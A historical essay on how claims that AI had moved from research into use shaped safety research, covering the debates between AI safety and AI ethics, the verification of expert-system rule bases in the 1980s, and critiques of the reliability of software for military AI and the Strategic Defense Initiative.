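# How claims about AI's current phase have shaped which safety problems were studied

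## Claims about AI's phase and how they could steer research

Since the early 1980s, researchers, companies and governments have announced several times that artificial intelligence (AI) has left the laboratory and entered use. In *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a 1980s feature in Time, the IBM executive in charge of AI recalled the moment when the technology "had gone past the research phase and had become commercial". In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter described capabilities that "cross the threshold from laboratory research to economically valuable technologies".

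The two statements are nearly interchangeable, but the IBM executive concluded that his company could make money, while the signatories concluded that it was time for research on keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial".

From here on, "phase claim" means a public statement about the stage AI has reached, for instance that it has moved from research into deployment. It describes the present, unlike a forecast, and covers all or much of the field, unlike a report that one program passed one test. People usually make such claims to support a conclusion about what to do. Someone who says AI is now in use, for example, may mean that it is time to buy it, regulate it, or find out how it fails.

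"AI" has referred to different technologies at different times. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules that its builders write after interviewing specialists. Mycin, a Stanford program from the mid-1970s that helped doctors diagnose infections, had about 500 such rules, according to Time. Deep learning, which took off in 2012, trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, either through further training or through instructions in the prompt. These changes in technology changed what safety researchers could do. A tester can read an expert system's rules and ask specialists whether they are right, but can't check a neural network this way because it has no such list of rules.

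### Near-term and long-term

People who debate which AI problems deserve attention have often sorted them into near-term and long-term. Near-term harms are those done to people by AI systems that are in use now or soon will be, such as errors, discrimination and loss of privacy. Long-term alignment work is research on making much more capable future systems pursue what people intend. A claim about AI's current phase does not fully determine which group a problem belongs in, even though the harms of systems already in use are near-term by definition.

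Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" blur four separate dimensions. They compared how five earlier texts used the terms and found that a writer may switch criteria partway through. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

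The first dimension, capabilities, is whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Research on self-driving car accidents, for example, concerns current systems. The next dimension, impacts, is how far ahead the effects reach, and here the split between near-term and long-term starts to fail. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of today's applications that rely on large amounts of data, which may be changing what people expect of privacy. The consequences of that change could last a very long time. Someone who files privacy under "near-term" will probably study leaks and consent forms and miss the slower change in expectations.

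Certainty is how well people understand the problem. Algorithmic bias is relatively well understood. Many people at the time thought control of a superhuman machine was poorly understood, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The last dimension, extremity, is how large the harm could be. The obvious example of an extreme problem is that advanced AI might wipe out humanity.

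All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity look more like reasons for choosing a subject. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that these two reasons drive much of the disagreement between the camps, because the largest possible harms also tend to be the most speculative. Moral differences add to it. Someone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first may study AI and social justice whatever the state of the technology.

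A phase claim bears directly on capabilities but, taken alone, has little bearing on the other three. A 2016 exchange illustrates the problem. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten human existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Etzioni had answered an argument about danger with a claim about phase. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether work on the risk was important and tractable at that point.

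Beliefs about AI's phase still matter to what people choose to study, most plainly because they change how much time people think they have. A researcher who expects very fast progress will find preparation for advanced AI urgent, while one who expects slow progress will see time to deal with today's problems first. Systems in use could also steer research in a more practical way, because they produce failures, complaints and data for researchers to examine.

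Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that thinking in two camps had led researchers to neglect the middle ground, such as AI's effects on particular sectors five to ten years out. That is plausible, but they based it on a comparison of definitions and did not count papers or grants, so it remains a conjecture.

### Safety and ethics

"AI safety" can mean all work on preventing harm from AI failures, or only work on misalignment (systems that pursue something other than what people intend), misuse, and loss of control of highly capable systems. AI ethics is research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, including work on fairness, accountability and privacy. Much of AI ethics counts as safety in the broad sense, but very little does in the narrow sense.

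Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defended a broad conception of the field, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts. They thought many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice often treat the field as the study of catastrophes from future systems. This worried them because a field's boundary affects who reads and works with whom, which experts policymakers consult, and how people set research priorities. Even their conception would leave out some of AI ethics, such as work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, which is a different question from whether they do harm.

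The definition of AI safety strongly affects any count of safety papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a broad definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*, which reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than human extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) deliberately used a narrow definition because AI companies use it in the frameworks that govern their own models. They put robustness in a separate reliability category. A paper on training a classifier from badly labeled examples would therefore count as AI safety under the first definition and as reliability research under the second. Neither definition is wrong, but sorting one year's papers by the broad one and the next year's by the narrow one would make the field appear to shrink even if it hadn't changed.

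The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics matters because the two communities believe they are competing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, described a continuing struggle between them over attention, public awareness and funding. The best-known argument on the ethics side is the distraction argument. As Roytburg and Miller (2025) described it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a focus on unlikely but enormous future risks takes talent, money and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially marginalized people. Some on the safety side answer that a catastrophe would be far worse than any present harm.

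Claims about AI's phase can support both fields. "AI is already everywhere" strengthens the case for studying present harms, and "AI is about to become far more capable" strengthens the case for preparing. Whether one kind of research takes resources from the other depends on budgets, which the literature says little about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade about 3,500 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage in any depth with the other field's concerns. This doesn't settle whether the fields compete for funding, because groups that ignore each other's work may still apply to the same funders or may have entirely separate ones.

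### Three questions to ask of a phase claim

To learn whether a phase claim changed what people studied, one has to ask three questions about it.

Claims about AI's phase are easier to judge when we know who made them and whether they were made independently. In *Artificial Intelligence: Out of the Lab and into Business*, Rhines (1985) described expert systems as a way to capture everything a human master of a subject knows. He was a vice president of Texas Instruments, and technology executives have commercial reasons to announce that a technology is ready. Academics who want money for safety research have reasons of their own. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), an article in *AI Magazine*, repeated the open letter's sentence about laboratory research almost word for word. The repetition shows how the claim spread,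 but it isn't a second, independent judgment that AI had moved beyond the laboratory.

People who make claims about AI's current phase sometimes name the safety problems they consider urgent, as the signatories of the 2015 letter did. A sales pitch may create a safety problem without mentioning one, because once a company relies on an expert system, someone has to check the rules. In such cases the link between claim and problem is an inference, and it needs support from what researchers and funders wrote at the time.

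Much of the evidence for a claim's influence comes from the dates of related funding, meetings and papers. A grant from the year before a claim cannot be its effect, unless the same people had already been making the claim in private, which does happen. A grant from the year after might be an effect or might already have been in preparation when the claim was made.

### Grants, workshops and papers

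Grants are the most direct evidence of priorities, because the funder could have spent the money elsewhere and often published a reason for its choice. Grant records list the recipient, the amount and usually the date, but they are weakest on what the money was used to study. A general-support grant pays for whatever an organization does, so if a center that studies both fairness and loss of control receives a million dollars, outsiders cannot tell how much went to each. An analyst who assigns the whole sum to "AI safety" is guessing. Public records also omit what companies spend on their own researchers, and a five-year grant can make interest seem to surge in the year it was announced.

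Workshop themes are a fair guide to what people thought was coming, because a few organizers can choose a theme and gather speakers within months, well before a new line of research yields finished papers. But many workshops are missing from the record. Roytburg and Miller drew on 12 conferences and included only workshops whose papers appeared in the official proceedings. Silva and Oduro covered only the main programs of ten conferences, so they counted no workshops. These rules are reasonable for a study of the 2020s, but in a study of an earlier decade they would miss the small meetings where new subjects tend to start. The workshops that do survive in the record are also likely to be the ones whose subjects later prospered, which makes earlier research look more purposeful than it was.

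Papers are the fullest record of research, showing what researchers finished and what reviewers accepted. The simplest mistake is to compare raw counts. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a subject whose share stayed constant would have almost tripled its output. Silva and Oduro therefore measured each subject's share of the papers accepted that year, which separates the subject's growth from that of the conferences.

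Using shares does not solve the problem of ambiguous keywords. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images or matching a system to human values, and "bias" can be statistical or social, so Silva and Oduro had a language model read each title and abstract instead of searching for keywords. Roytburg and Miller combined the two methods. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model discard irrelevant papers, and scored the remaining 6,442 by the proportion of safety keywords among the matches, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety. This scoring is easy to check, but a paper's score can shift toward the other field if its authors describe the same research in different words.

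Relabeling of this kind is probably the hardest fault to correct over forty years. A group that has worked on robustness for a decade can add the word "safety" to its abstracts when funders start to look for it, and its old field is then counted as a new one. Work can also lose a label. The title of Phillips's (1999) MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, refers to the habit of no longer calling a program AI once it does its job. Tests of a working expert system might then appear under software engineering, where a search for "AI" would miss them.

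The two fields also publish in different places, and no choice of keywords can correct for this. AI ethics has two well-known conferences of its own, both dating from 2018, while narrow AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that their method missed most preprints, as well as online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion takes place. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they had not been peer reviewed and because many would later reappear as conference papers and be counted twice. Both decisions are reasonable, but they undercount narrow safety work, especially from the years before the large conferences took an interest in it.

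### Three ways a claim and research could be related

Suppose reliable records show that a claim about AI's phase appeared at about the same time as a rise in some kind of safety research. Three relations between the two could explain this timing.

The claim may have steered the research, meaning that without it the work would have been smaller, later, or about something else. If so, we would expect funding and papers to come after the claim and concentrate on the problems it made urgent, and ideally the papers would cite it.

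Alternatively, researchers or funders may have turned to a problem first, and someone then made the claim to describe the shift in public, perhaps to win more support for it. The signatories of the 2015 letter pointed back to a panel on AI's long-term future that the field's main professional society had convened in 2008 and 2009.

The claims and the research may also have had a common cause. A jump in what AI systems could do might prompt executives to announce a new phase and, independently, prompt researchers to study new failures. The research would then have grown even if nobody had announced anything. More than one of these explanations can be true. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, attributes the inflow of talent and funding after 2014 both to the attention Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*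 received and to the success of deep learning. The book and the technical advance came within about two years of each other, so a yearly count of papers can't be used to determine how much of the growth each caused.

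## Expert systems in commercial use and the testing of rule bases, 1980 to 1994

In 1984 two writers in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told researchers that business had changed their field. Kaplan (1984) wrote in *The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence* that the press, financiers and entrepreneurs had joined a once quiet academic community. Three months later, Hart (1984) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Transition* that AI had grown in fifteen years from the preoccupation of a few scientists into a "thriving enterprise". Rhines, the Texas Instruments executive, made his claim a year later in a business strategy journal.

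Time's feature on expert systems of 28 March 1988 reported that IBM had 50 systems running and that Herbert Schorr, who led its AI work, expected the number to double each year. Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. IBM's first system, which diagnosed faults in disk drives during final testing, had reportedly cost about $100,000 and was saving $12 million a year. Time put the total in daily use across business and government at 1,000 to 3,000, up from "scarcely a handful" eighteen months earlier and growing by 50% a year. These last figures are inconsistent, because a handful of systems growing at that rate would number only about ten after eighteen months. The growth was probably less sudden than Time suggested, and the wide range of the estimate suggests that nobody had a reliable count.

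### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best evidence for the commercial claims was XCON, a program that checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers chose from a very large range of parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors had caught these mistakes by hand, which delayed production. XCON's creator, John McDermott, explained in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the program took a purchase order, worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical machine fitted together. He dated its regular use to January 1980, while *Time* gave 1981. By 1988 it was configuring almost every Digital computer and, according to *Time*, saving the company $25 million a year.

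XCON was harder to keep correct than to install. Polit, one of Digital's AI specialists, recorded in *R1 and Beyond* (1984) that Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program with about 750 rules in 1980. It had about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 by the time he wrote, because Digital kept changing its products. The company had handed the program to a group of mostly engineers who were not AI experts, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. Digital then set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for this work.

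Polit presented this as a lesson in staffing, but it was also a safety problem in the broad sense. An engineer who adds one rule to 2,500 can't easily foresee how it will interact with the others, and the change may cause a program that had given good advice to give bad advice.

### The 1984 panel and the "AI Winter"

At the AAAI's 1984 conference, a panel discussed whether the commercial excitement would end badly. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott behind XCON) opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US program to develop military AI, collapses, every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He thought even a milder version was unlikely,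 but said that some people called this the "AI Winter". An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the term to this debate, but his wording shows that people were already using it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried about the science. He said that as he learned more about why the hard problems were hard, he saw fewer people working on them, because joining a start-up or taking contract work was easier than running a university laboratory. Someone from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. He feared that newcomers would "begin to believe that a Ph.D means building another expert system". Schank had founded companies himself and wanted some of his colleagues to build products, but he objected to a field that did nothing else.

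Others on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some expert-system companies to fail but government funding to continue. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He thought someone who had expected a system never to make mistakes would simply become better informed. An audience member asked which expert systems from the previous five years were operating successfully, and said he couldn't see any besides XCON. McDermott listed several, but admitted that he didn't know how much the companies outside Digital were using theirs. The claim in 1984 that AI had entered commercial use therefore rested heavily on XCON.

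The panelists mostly treated errors as a threat to AI's reputation and funding, and said little about the people who might act on a wrong answer. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, came closest to proposing a safety agenda. He urged researchers to take a position on job losses and on governments' use of large databases to invade privacy, much as people expected physicists to care about arms control. None of the four speakers who followed him took this up in their opening remarks.

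### Workshops and funders

Engineers started checking rule bases before most of these announcements. In 1982 a Stanford group wrote a program to look for missing, redundant and conflicting rules in ONCOCIN, a medical expert system. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Preece, 1994) described the program as generally believed to be the first tool of its kind. The aerospace company Lockheed began developing its own tools in 1985, and AT&T Bell Laboratories followed in 1987.

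A research community with regular meetings formed later. O'Leary (1994), in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, counted about 125 papers at five AAAI workshops held between 1988 and 1992. The international and European AI conferences also held workshops. He attributed this "explosion of activity" to companies' need to test the many expert systems they had built since the mid-1980s, and to the growing role of such systems in critical settings such as aerospace and medicine. O'Leary had edited the proceedings of one of the workshops, so he knew the field well but also had a stake in its importance. He did not say what share of all AI papers the 125 made up.

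Funding for this work came largely from public bodies that were concerned about their own systems or wanted to support an industry. O'Leary named DARPA, NASA and ESPRIT, the European Community's research program in information technology, as funders. One ESPRIT project, VALID, produced a set of seven tools. DARPA paid for a faster version of one of Lockheed's checkers. According to Preece, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an electricity industry institute funded a study of whether 134 methods for testing ordinary software would also work on expert systems. Bell Canada paid for much of the development of Preece's own checker.

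NASA also commissioned a report from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. Rushby (1988) closed the report, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, with an explicit claim about AI's phase. He wrote that expert systems had been a research topic until very recently, and that few people had paid attention to assuring their quality. He said the field needed methods for assuring quality now that organizations were putting some of these systems into operation.

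This is good evidence that the move into commercial use shaped the research, because a researcher gave it as his reason at the time, but it is weaker evidence that public announcements did. The Stanford checker came before the articles by Kaplan, Hart and Rhines, and Digital's engineers would have struggled with XCON regardless of what magazines published. The announcements could still have contributed indirectly by persuading more companies to buy systems that someone then had to test.

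### Finding anomalies in a rule base

Researchers in this field distinguished verification, which is checking that a team built the system correctly, from validation, which is checking that the team built the right system. Much of the early work was verification, mostly a search for anomalies, which are patterns in the rules that suggest a mistake. Preece and Shinghal formally defined four kinds of anomaly: redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency.

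All four can occur in a very small program. Imagine an expert system that advises the operator of a hospital boiler and reports every conclusion it reaches. Its inputs are the boiler's pressure, its water level and the state of a backup boiler, and it has six rules:

1. If the pressure is high, the boiler is unsafe.
2. If the water level is low, the boiler is unsafe.
3. If the boiler is unsafe, the operator should shut it down.
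4. If the pressure is high, the operator should shut the boiler down.
5. If the backup boiler is out of service, the operator should keep the boiler running.
6. If the operator should shut the boiler down, the boiler is unsafe.

Rules 3 and 6 are circular. To establish that the boiler is unsafe, the program may check whether the operator should shut it down, which depends on whether the boiler is unsafe. The program may then loop forever. Some checkers can't examine longer chains of rules until an engineer has broken such loops, so suppose the engineer deletes rule 6.

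Rule 4 is now redundant because rules 1 and 3 together already produce the advice to shut down a boiler with high pressure. Preece defines a rule as redundant if removing it would not change the final conclusions for any set of inputs that could really occur. Rule 4 does no harm today, but if an engineer later decides that high pressure is safe in certain conditions and corrects rule 1, the system will still give the old advice because of rule 4.

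Ambivalence is more dangerous. A rule base is ambivalent if some possible set of inputs leads to incompatible conclusions. For example, if the pressure is high while the backup boiler is out of service, rules 1 and 3 produce an instruction to shut the boiler down and rule 5 produces an instruction to keep it running. For the checker to detect this conflict, a person must first declare that "shut down" and "keep running" are incompatible.

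Finally, suppose that the pressure and water level are normal and the backup boiler works. The program should say to keep the boiler running, but no rule applies, so the operator gets no advice. This is deficiency, the failure to reach a conclusion that the program ought to reach from a possible set of inputs. Here it affects the boiler's most ordinary state, which the rule writers may have overlooked because they were thinking about emergencies.

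A person can find all this by reading when there are six rules, but checking hundreds takes a program, and chains of rules are the hardest part to check. Preece's checker, COVER, ran its fastest tests first. Simple integrity checks, such as looking for conditions that no input could satisfy, took time proportional to the number of rules, *n*. Comparing every pair of rules took time proportional to *n*². To check chains, COVER had to list every set of inputs that could lead to a chosen conclusion. The number of these sets grows as *s*ᶜ, where *s* is the number of rules that can establish a given item and *c* is the length of the chains. With three rules per item, a chain of four steps gives 81 sets and a chain of eight gives 6,561, and COVER then had to compare the sets with one another.

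O'Leary reported that COVER took between about 6 minutes and more than 3 hours to check five expert systems on a Sun workstation. A rival program, DIVER, found the anomalies in one system in 10 minutes, where COVER had needed 3.5 hours. KB-Reducer, the checker from Bell Laboratories, needed 10 hours to check 570 rules. These times were tolerable for an overnight check, but an engineer could hardly repeat it after each small change.

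The checkers found real faults. COVER found them in systems at Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services, and its simplest checks caught the largest share. Boeing ran KB-Reducer on seven of its systems and found various faults. However, the first published version of KB-Reducer's redundancy test was itself unreliable, because its results depended on the order in which it processed the rules, and its author later had to replace the test.

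None of these checks can establish whether the rules are true. If the boiler becomes dangerous at 8 bar but the specialist told the programmers that "high" means above 10, the rules could pass all four tests and still let the boiler explode. COVER would also not detect that the rules omitted gas leaks, because it looked for missing cases only among combinations of facts that the existing rules already connected. Preece considered this a fundamental limit of all anomaly checkers, since they inspect the form of the rules and cannot compare them with the world. The checkers also gave false alarms, because many real programs relied on the order in which rules fired, so two rules that looked contradictory might never conflict in use.

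### "How badly can it fail?"

In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a paper for the first AAAI workshop in August 1988, Rushby (1988) argued that for many systems the important question about deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works, which people often asked instead. This is clearest for safety-critical systems, but he thought it applied wherever some failures would do far more harm than the system's normal operation did good.

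The designers of Mycin, the Stanford program for diagnosing infections, evaluated it by mixing its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and giving them all to a panel of experts who did not know which were which. The experts judged Mycin correct in 65% of cases, and none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. This was an impressive overall result, but the evaluation did not measure whether the mistakes in the other 35% of cases would have been minor or fatal.

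In his NASA report, Rushby explained why the second question was hard to answer for expert systems. Engineers normally test software against a written statement of what it should do, and AI software generally had none. Users might not know the right answer either, so a mistake could go unnoticed until an autopsy was done or a mechanic took an engine apart.

His solution was to divide the requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover ordinary matters such as input formats and speed, and engineers can specify these as exactly as for any other program. Competency requirements cover whatever depends on knowledge or human skill. He divided these into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly it may perform. Desired competency may have to stay vague, for example "as good as a factory expert", but minimum competency can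 sometimes be exact.

Rushby's example was an SRI program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, let alone prove that the program had found it. But the plane had to stay balanced throughout the flight, even if crews moved heavy vehicles around inside it to drop them by parachute. A second, much simpler program could calculate the center of gravity at every stage of unloading for each plan. The planner might still waste space, but the second program would catch any plan that made the aircraft unstable before it was used.

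Minimum requirements work well where people can state the unacceptable outcome in advance and a machine can check for it. They are harder to apply to medicine, where a harmful recommendation may look much like a good one. Rushby expected exact minimum requirements to be most feasible for optimization programs such as the aircraft loader.

He also recommended that developers of critical applications give up rule-based expert systems unless a causal model of the subject supported the rules. He thought rules taken from an expert's "war stories" might be interesting research but were not ready for serious use, because nobody could explain why they were the right rules. One objection was that human experts often have no explicit model either. He replied that people also bring common sense to their work, and that society tolerates more errors from people than from machines. Others argued that AI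 programs need not be consistent or complete because people aren't. He accepted this for research, but not for a program that advises pilots in an emergency. He reached the awkward conclusion that the software with the strictest requirements should behave least like AI.

### What NASA found in practice

NASA expected to use many expert systems on its planned Space Station Freedom, so IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center surveyed developers and users to find out how they actually tested such systems. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, reported answers from 70 people on 60 projects, with follow-up interviews. About 70% of the systems were in operation and the rest were prototypes. Most of them diagnosed faults, and 73% were in aerospace.

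The respondents rated 75% of the systems as less accurate than they had expected, and 62% as less accurate than the human expert. Fifty-two percent of the systems had no written requirements. Developers spent an average of 24% of their effort on verification and validation, and relied heavily on the expert to look over the rules and results. Many said they tested the rules themselves, but the interviews showed that they usually tested each rule in isolation and did not try to cover interactions between rules. Such testing would miss the ambivalence in the boiler example, which appears only when several rules apply at once.

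Yet 96% of the respondents who gave an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as typical conventional software. The accuracy figures are also estimates, and without written requirements respondents had little to check either judgment against. Because of this, and because 93% of the respondents were developers, the survey is better evidence of how people worked than of how often their systems failed. All of the users said that verification and validation were hard, but only about five users responded.

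Some of the "prototypes" already had users, and one respondent described a system as "just a prototype but we have many users". This matters for claims about AI's phase because a system could move from research into use without anyone deciding it was ready. Some teams recognized the danger and took steps to stop people from relying on their prototypes by accident.

Kelley and colleagues then examined the space station's existing rules for testing software, which its planners had written without expert systems in mind. Of 50 distinct requirements, 34 could apply to expert systems with little change. The other 16 were unusually difficult or impossible to satisfy, often because they assumed detailed written requirements or a step-by-step development process.

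The team decided that the quickest remedy was to teach developers existing methods. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, described a four-day course covering more than fifty techniques. Developers liked it, but when the team contacted a small sample several weeks later, most had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. The team therefore worked directly with two NASA projects.

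One project was a program that helped flight controllers spot electrical faults on the Space Shuttle. Its developers had considered testing finished if the program passed about ten special cases. The team helped them draft proper requirements, but its time ran out before formal testing began, and the developers did not keep to the new approach as well as the team had hoped. The other project was to assess prototypes for the space station, but the station's design changed so much that no prototype reached the stage where the team would have checked it for correctness. French and colleagues called the results "only moderately successful at best". They blamed consulting periods of six to eight months, which were too short, and small projects that had no fixed process to build the methods into.

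### After the market shrank

Many companies that sold expert-system technology were in trouble before most of this research appeared. The market for Lisp machines, specialized computers for AI programming, collapsed in 1987. The newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, looking back on 1989, described three hard years for the makers of these machines and most vendors of expert-system tools. But IBM, Digital and Sun, which sold ordinary computers to the companies that used expert systems, were doing well and expected such systems to help them sell more hardware in the 1990s. Many customers kept using expert systems even after the AI winter Drew McDermott had warned of reached some of their suppliers.

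Research on testing rule bases followed the commercial use of expert systems. All five workshops that O'Leary counted took place after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Two more followed in 1993, and another was planned for 1994. Some of this activity may reflect a delay, since projects that start in good years still produce papers in bad ones. But a field that depended mainly on commercial excitement would probably have started to shrink sooner.

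By 1994, Preece wrote, Lockheed had stopped developing its most ambitious checker and nobody was using it, partly because the programming language it was written in made it hard to move to other computers. Boeing was using KB-Reducer, although AT&T, where the tool originated, never put it into operation. Researchers were also turning to programs in which an expert system was only one part, alongside databases and conventional code. This would have made later work harder to recognize as AI research.

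It is unclear whether researchers on machine-learning safety later built on this work. COVER would have been little use to them, because it could check only written rules. Rushby's distinction between desired and minimum competency doesn't depend on rules, so they could have applied it directly. But people who test dangerous machines can easily arrive at such an idea on their own, so citations would be needed to show that the researchers got it from him.

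## Military AI in the 1980s and the fear of unreliable software

While companies were buying expert systems to check orders and diagnose disk drives, the US Defense Department was planning to use the same technology in battle. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) laid out the plan for the initiative whose collapse Drew McDermott imagined on the AAAI panel a year later. *Strategic Computing* declared that "we stand at the threshold of a new generation of computing technology". It described the advances in expert systems as perhaps the most stunning, and said some systems already matched capable humans at analyzing a situation. It rated computer vision, speech recognition and language understanding as moderately developed.

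DARPA's case for military AI began with the failure of a computer-controlled radar that one side had used to track enemy aircraft in a then-recent conflict. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them. The fix was simple, but the troops couldn't program it, so engineers had to write new software at home and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted programs that could cope with such surprises, or that people could at least change quickly.

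DARPA proposed three demonstrations. An autonomous land vehicle would plan its own route and travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. It would need about 6,500 rules and have to run 7,000 rules a second, whereas existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. A "pilot's associate" would watch for malfunctions, take over routine chores and advise on tactics. A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group would guess the enemy's intentions, propose courses of action, simulate their outcomes and send out the orders once the commander had chosen. DARPA estimated that the carrier system would need 20,000 rules. By DARPA's own figures, the technology was ready for a large development effort but far from ready for combat.

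DARPA budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and about $600 million for the first five years, and expected spending to peak around the end of the decade. The program ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to the standard history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned that book and later withdrew its support, partly because its new office director feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash.

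The plan also mentioned defense against nuclear missiles, where DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems because people would be too slow. President Reagan had called for such a defense seven months earlier, in March 1983. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a separate and much larger program, but the same critics opposed both.

### The case against trusting the software

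The critics had organized before either program existed. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, traced Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Its members debated whether to call military computing wrong or unworkable, and mostly chose unworkable. In a 1984 article on Strategic Computing, three CPSR leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They concluded that nobody should use them for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

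Borning (1987) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. One of his examples was a false alert on October 5, 1960, when the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9%. A radar in Greenland had detected a real reflection from the rising moon. No equipment had broken, but the people who specified how the system should respond had not thought about the moon.

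Some computer scientists hoped to prevent software failures through program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained why such a proof would not have stopped the warning system from mistaking the moon for missiles in 1960. A specification describes a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. The designers of some traffic lights, for instance, modeled vehicles as objects with enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so the lights often failed to detect bicycles. A proof can show that a program fits the model, but there was no theory of how well a model fits the world. Borning suggested calling such a proof one of "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

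Engineers usually find such omissions through testing and use. The moon rises every day, so the warning system's failure to account for it came to light soon after the system started operating. Other faults might appear only when both superpowers were on high alert or already at war, and nobody could safely create those conditions for a test. Simulations help, but their designers can include only the circumstances they have thought of. Borning made the same objection to DARPA's battle management system, which would probably give useful advice only in situations that the experts behind its rules had foreseen.

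This objection doesn't apply equally to all of DARPA's projects. Engineers could drive the land vehicle over rough ground, and DARPA planned to try the pilot's associate in simulators with combat pilots and then in research aircraft. The agency had chosen the applications partly to expose problems that appear when a laboratory program grows to a realistic size. The objection applies most strongly to missile defense, because a full test would have required a nuclear war.

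David Parnas, a software engineering expert, sat on a panel that advised the SDI organization on computing. He had consulted on military projects for years and had no general objection to weapons research. In June 1985 he resigned and submitted eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), explaining why nobody could trust the software. He began with the difference between software and most other engineered products. A beam bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so a limited number of tests can rule out surprises. In software, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all.

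Parnas thought that military software becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. An SDI system could not be repaired this way, because the war would be over before anyone could correct the program. Its designers also would not know exactly what it had to shoot at, because the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Parnas did not expect AI research to solve either problem.

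The critics also worried that people would have no time to overrule a mistake. In 1960 the officers on duty had time to consider that international tension was fairly low and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip put random digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and about 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Officers at three command posts then compared their displays, noticed that they disagreed and followed no logical pattern, and canceled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. SDI's weapons would have had to attack Soviet missiles within about 90 seconds of a launch, while the rockets were still burning.

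Smith saw a dilemma for anyone who wanted proofs. Leaving room for human judgment makes a system harder to verify, because nobody can formally specify what people will do, but excluding it makes errors that the designers missed harder to catch and correct.

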